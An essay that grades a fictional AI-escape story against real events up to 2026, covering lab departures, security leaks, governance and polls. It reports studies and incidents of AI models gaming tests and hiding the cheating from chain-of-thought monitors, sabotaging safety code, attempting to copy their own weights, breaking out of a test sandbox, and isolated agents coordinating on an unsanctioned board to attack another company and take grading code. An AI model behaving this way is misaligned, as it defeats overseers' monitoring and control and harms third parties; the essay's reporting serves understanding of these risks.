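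In March 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, described a model in training that learned to pass programming tests without writing working programs. The model often stated its plan in its written reasoning. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it could see only the first model's actions. The researchers then penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training under this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

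METR's results are more directly relevant to automated research. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), Von Arx, Chan and Barnes found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts on a broad set of software tasks and in 30% of attempts on a set of AI research tasks. They suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see how they would be scored. When they asked o3 afterwards whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times, so it was not simply misunderstanding the job.

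This supports Browning's worries, but it is also a problem for his account of the speed-up. His automated lab tests ideas in parallel and acts on the results. If its researchers fake a good result in a third of their experiments, people have to check the work, which is slow.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to cheat would also misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

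The team had made the cheating easy to learn, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary products. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. Apparently the model had been learning something about what kind of system it was, and the instruction changed what it learned.

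The story's dated claims don't include a separate row for the worry about reward hacking. Its rating would be "late or altered", because the strongest evidence came in 2025. It was still one of Mukobi's better forecasts. Reward hacking was already a well-known problem, but in 2023 many people expected language models to be largely free of it because they learn from human writing.

### What sparse autoencoders could and couldn't do

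As Mukobi predicted, sparse autoencoders reached models the size of GPT-3 by mid-2024 but could not detect deception in the largest models.

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the tool to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main products. Their largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, though about two thirds never became active in a large sample of text. The rest included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in computer code, and for lying and secrecy. Turning a feature up could change the model's answers. The researchers warned readers not to conclude much from the existence of a feature for deception. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, so the feature can be active when the model itself is honest.

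Two weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), in which they trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. To measure how much it missed, they replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's version of it. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had left out information that mattered a great deal to GPT-4's performance, and that information could include signs of deception.

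Neither company had published the size of its model, but GPT-4 was almost certainly larger than GPT-3, so the claim gets "on time".

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders for a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*). The team compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples to recognize one pattern in a model's activity. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team decided to make this line of research a lower priority.

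Harmful intent in a user differs from deception by a model, but simple probes have also detected deception better than Browning's pessimism would suggest. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers from a 70-billion-parameter model while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations. They still considered the method too weak to be a robust defence, partly because they had to create the deception themselves to get examples.

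### The escape

No AI system escaped from Google in December 2024, and nobody has reported one running in unauthorized data centres by the end of 2025. The grade is "did not happen" rather than the more generous "untested", because a model can break out of a test environment without a hundredfold research speed-up, as the events of 2026 showed.

In the same month as the fictional escape, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models a goal and let them find documents saying that their developers planned to replace them. Some models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. OpenAI reported that o1 did this in 2% of cases. The files and servers were fake, so the tests could show that models would sometimes try to escape, but not that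 they could succeed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether models can replicate themselves, separately from whether they are inclined to. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families. On only the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine. Models struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. The researchers concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat, but that they were improving quickly.

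Allowing ten attempts is generous. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. In a real escape, the model would have to get through every stage in turn, and a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

The event closest to Browning's account happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

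Mukobi was broadly right. A leading lab lost control of systems inside its own test environment, which then accessed computers without permission and harmed another company. The break-in came about 19 months after the fictional one, but well before his median guess of three years from December 2023.

METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That goal is much narrower than ALICE's, which involves collecting money and raw materials and telephoning the president, and it makes the incident closer to the reward hacking of 2025 than to a bid for power. OpenAI had also assigned the agents hacking exercises, so attacking computers was already part of their task. The incident involved hundreds of agents from a lab that still needed human researchers, whereas Browning describes a single system smarter than everyone who ever lived. Mukobi tied the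 loss of control to superintelligence, but it happened before superintelligence existed.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Where Mukobi was wrong about the speed-up and the escape, he had things happening too soon. Most forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was.

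Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed that figure by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but they reached 94% by September.

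These forecasts cover sales and test scores and began more than a year after Mukobi's story, so they don't make his timetable any more accurate. But they do count against treating its failure as evidence that AI progress is generally slower than people expect. Of the groups Todd scored, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated progress, as Mukobi did, and their overestimate was small.

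## Safety staff, stolen secrets and governments

In the story, part of the Superalignment team stays at OpenAI after the failed coup in June 2024, hoping to use the company's lead to align the first AGI. Others quit and are vague about their reasons until memos leak. A new alignment lab called Embedded Intent also appears.

### The departures of 2024

The real departures peaked a month earlier. On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever announced he was leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same day. By 17 May OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding its work into other research, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

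Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained by late August. This is one critic's estimate, and OpenAI did not address it in its reply to Fortune. If it is roughly right, Browning's description of a team in which "a good chunk" stayed and "many" quit is very close to what happened.

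Sutskever founded the new lab, Safe Superintelligence Inc., on 19 June with Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. The founders promised that commercial pressure would not distract them from safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. But the company set out to build superintelligence itself, so "alignment lab" describes only half of its purpose. Leike went to Anthropic instead, as Quartz noted. By August 2026, Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion but had not shown the public a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

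The resignations and the new lab both get "on time".

The coup did not happen, and nobody is known to have tried to remove Sam Altman again in 2024. Two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the exits weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". The safety staff did lose influence, as they do in the story, but over many months and without a decisive confrontation.

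The story's prediction that OpenAI would aim to automate AI research is rated "late or altered". The company had planned an automated alignment researcher since 2023, but Altman did not give public target dates for an automated AI researcher until October 2025.

### Why they left

In the story, Browning says the people who left cited "deep disagreements over company direction", a phrase that conceals a secret breakthrough. Leike used nearly the same phrase when he wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time. But he also explained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute", in words that Lawfare also quoted.

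The complaint about computing power had a basis, since Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the promised fifth of the company's computing power. The labs in Mukobi's story have computing power to spare, so their safety researchers would have had no reason to quarrel over it.

Others gave reasons closer to the story's plot. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. By then he was asking for independent oversight of the labs (Saunders, 2024). Kokotajlo suspected that many of his colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. None of them publicly gave a plan to automate research as the reason for leaving.

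Some departures were mysterious at first, as in the story, but for a contractual reason. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running record on LessWrong, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. It barred former employees from ever criticizing the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign risked losing their equity. After Piper's reports, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity and began releasing former staff from the terms. Leaked documents did shape the public argument, as Mukobi expected, but they concerned employment contracts rather than a new kind of AI.

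On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The thirteen asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, to let staff raise concerns openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. In Mukobi's story, safety staff either fight inside the company or leave it, and none campaigns for a legal or contractual right to speak.

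### Was another split easy to foresee?

A LessWrong reader quoted the story's paragraphs about the resignations and the hack, and commented that "so many of the sociological predictions became true" while the technical ones were "(thankfully) lagging behind". The comment presumably dates from May 2024 or later, since the departures it seems to refer to had not happened before then. It was a fair assessment of the June events.

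This was also the easiest part of the story to predict. OpenAI had already split over safety when Dario and Daniela Amodei left and started Anthropic in 2021. After the board crisis of November 2023, it was fairly easy to guess who would leave next. Gizmodo pointed out that Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo were missing from an early copy of the staff letter supporting Altman, though they may have signed a later one. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his doubts predated the crisis and that the removal of three safety-minded board members "sort of sealed the deal".

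Someone who knew all this in December 2023 could have predicted with some confidence that safety staff would resign from OpenAI within a year. Predicting the timing to within about a month of the peak was partly luck. Predicting the new lab was more impressive, because most people who leave an AI company join an existing one. The commenter's distinction between social and technical forecasts works less well for the rest of the plot, since a theft by state-backed hackers and an emergency federal institute are social forecasts too.

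### Who wanted secrecy

In the story, safety staff persuade the labs' leaders not to announce their breakthrough, and the public doesn't learn of it until June. OpenAI's actual work on reasoning stayed mostly hidden until July 2024, when Reuters described a project code-named Strawberry, and the company released o1 in September. Both dates fall within three months of the story's June date, so the secrecy claim is "on time". The claim deserves little credit, because companies rarely announce unfinished products and rumours about Q\* were already circulating when Mukobi wrote.

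Mukobi's safety researchers treat secrecy as a way to slow a race. In reality, when OpenAI hid o1's full written reasoning from users, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Many real safety staff wanted more openness and had come to see secrecy as a way for companies to avoid scrutiny. The signatories of the June letter objected that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI.

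Whether the labs kept their early reasoning models off the open internet "cannot be told". OpenAI ran o1's hacking tests in isolated environments, but one test showed how isolation can fail. When the computer it was supposed to attack did not start properly, the model scanned the test network, found a control interface that OpenAI had misconfigured, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless, and the model did not reach the outside world.

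### The theft of July 2024

In the story, a group of thieves called Shadow Phoenix, with considerable help from Russia, breaks into OpenAI using automated phishing messages and software flaws.

On 4 July 2024, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that a hacker really had stolen secrets from OpenAI, but in early 2023. The hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of the company's technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

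The month of the report is a coincidence, and the event came before Mukobi wrote the story, but the event supports his view of the labs' security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, had sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, reportedly for leaking, and he said the memo had played a part, which the company denied. Saunders told the Senate that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

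Russian state hackers did break into Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group working for Russian intelligence had read some senior employees' email, and in March it said the group had also accessed some of the company's source code. Microsoft did not report any theft of AI models.

Weights have leaked from other companies. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them as a torrent. Mukobi may have got the detail about torrent sites from this leak. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a model that Mistral had shared privately. Neither leak required a break-in or involved one of the most capable models of its day.

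No leading lab had publicly confirmed the theft of a flagship model's weights by December 2026. The theft counts as "did not happen" rather than "cannot be told" because the weights in Mukobi's story end up on torrent sites, where people would have noticed them. A secret theft is still possible, since OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year.

### How the method spread without a theft

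In the story, the theft starts a race. Once QStar-2's design documents are out, "everyone from Together AI to the Chinese" begins to build goal-optimizers. Together AI is an American company that rents out computing power and develops open models.

The race did start, and it did not depend on stolen weights. Within three months of OpenAI announcing o1, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had both released reasoning models, DeepSeek as an online preview and Alibaba with published weights. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. OpenAI's public lead in this kind of training had lasted about four months.

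Together AI joined in April 2025. With Agentica, a research group from Berkeley, it released DeepCoder, a programming model with 14 billion parameters. The team started with a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and trained it further on about 24,000 programming problems. The model earned 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it could not collect points by solving only the easy cases. Its score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 53% to 60.6%, about the same as a low-effort version of OpenAI's o3-mini. Training took 32 chips for two and a half weeks, which would cost roughly $27,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

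In July the two groups released DeepSWE, an agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning to fix bugs in real software projects. So the company Mukobi named built something like a small goal-optimizer within a year of the date he gave. His forecast that the method would spread is rated "late or altered".

In January 2025 OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models for training without permission. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation can copy much of a model's skill but not its weights, and it works through the same public service that paying customers use.

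Mukobi wrote in the comments that the story showed coordination, governance and security to be more important than interpretability if AGI was very near. The case for security is weaker than he suggested. Perfect security at OpenAI would have protected its weights, but competitors could still learn from o1's release that the approach worked, and several then developed it independently. To prevent this, a lab would also have had to keep its results secret and give up the revenue from selling the model.

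### Governments

In the story, an executive order creates a defence institute within the Department of Homeland Security in response to an escape. Both the order and the institute are "untested" because no such escape has happened.

The department did have an AI body in 2024, the AI Safety and Security Board. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for it, so Mukobi could have known about the plan. In April 2024 the department named the board's 22 members, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They advised on the use of AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure, but had no authority over the labs. The US AI Safety Institute, at the Commerce Department, worked more directly with the models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release.

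In January 2025, the month of Browning's briefing, the executive branch moved in the opposite direction. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The US government became more active on AI in 2026, before any superintelligence existed. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. US officials stepped in before a general release, whereas officials in Mukobi's story have to improvise after the disaster.

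### Public opinion

Browning mentions that opposition to building AGI or superintelligence has reached an all-time high in polls by the end of 2024. Like the frauds and riots mentioned alongside it, this is a reaction to ALICE, so it counts as "untested".

Opposition was already high without an AI escape. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which argues for stricter rules, found that 63% of American voters wanted regulation to aim at preventing superintelligence. Two years later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend, and both sponsors wanted to find opposition.

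Pew Research Center has no such stake and has asked the same question for years. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 46% of registered voters had a negative view of AI and 26% a positive one. The sharp rise in Pew's figures came before Mukobi published the story, and no similar rise followed the releases of o1 and R1.
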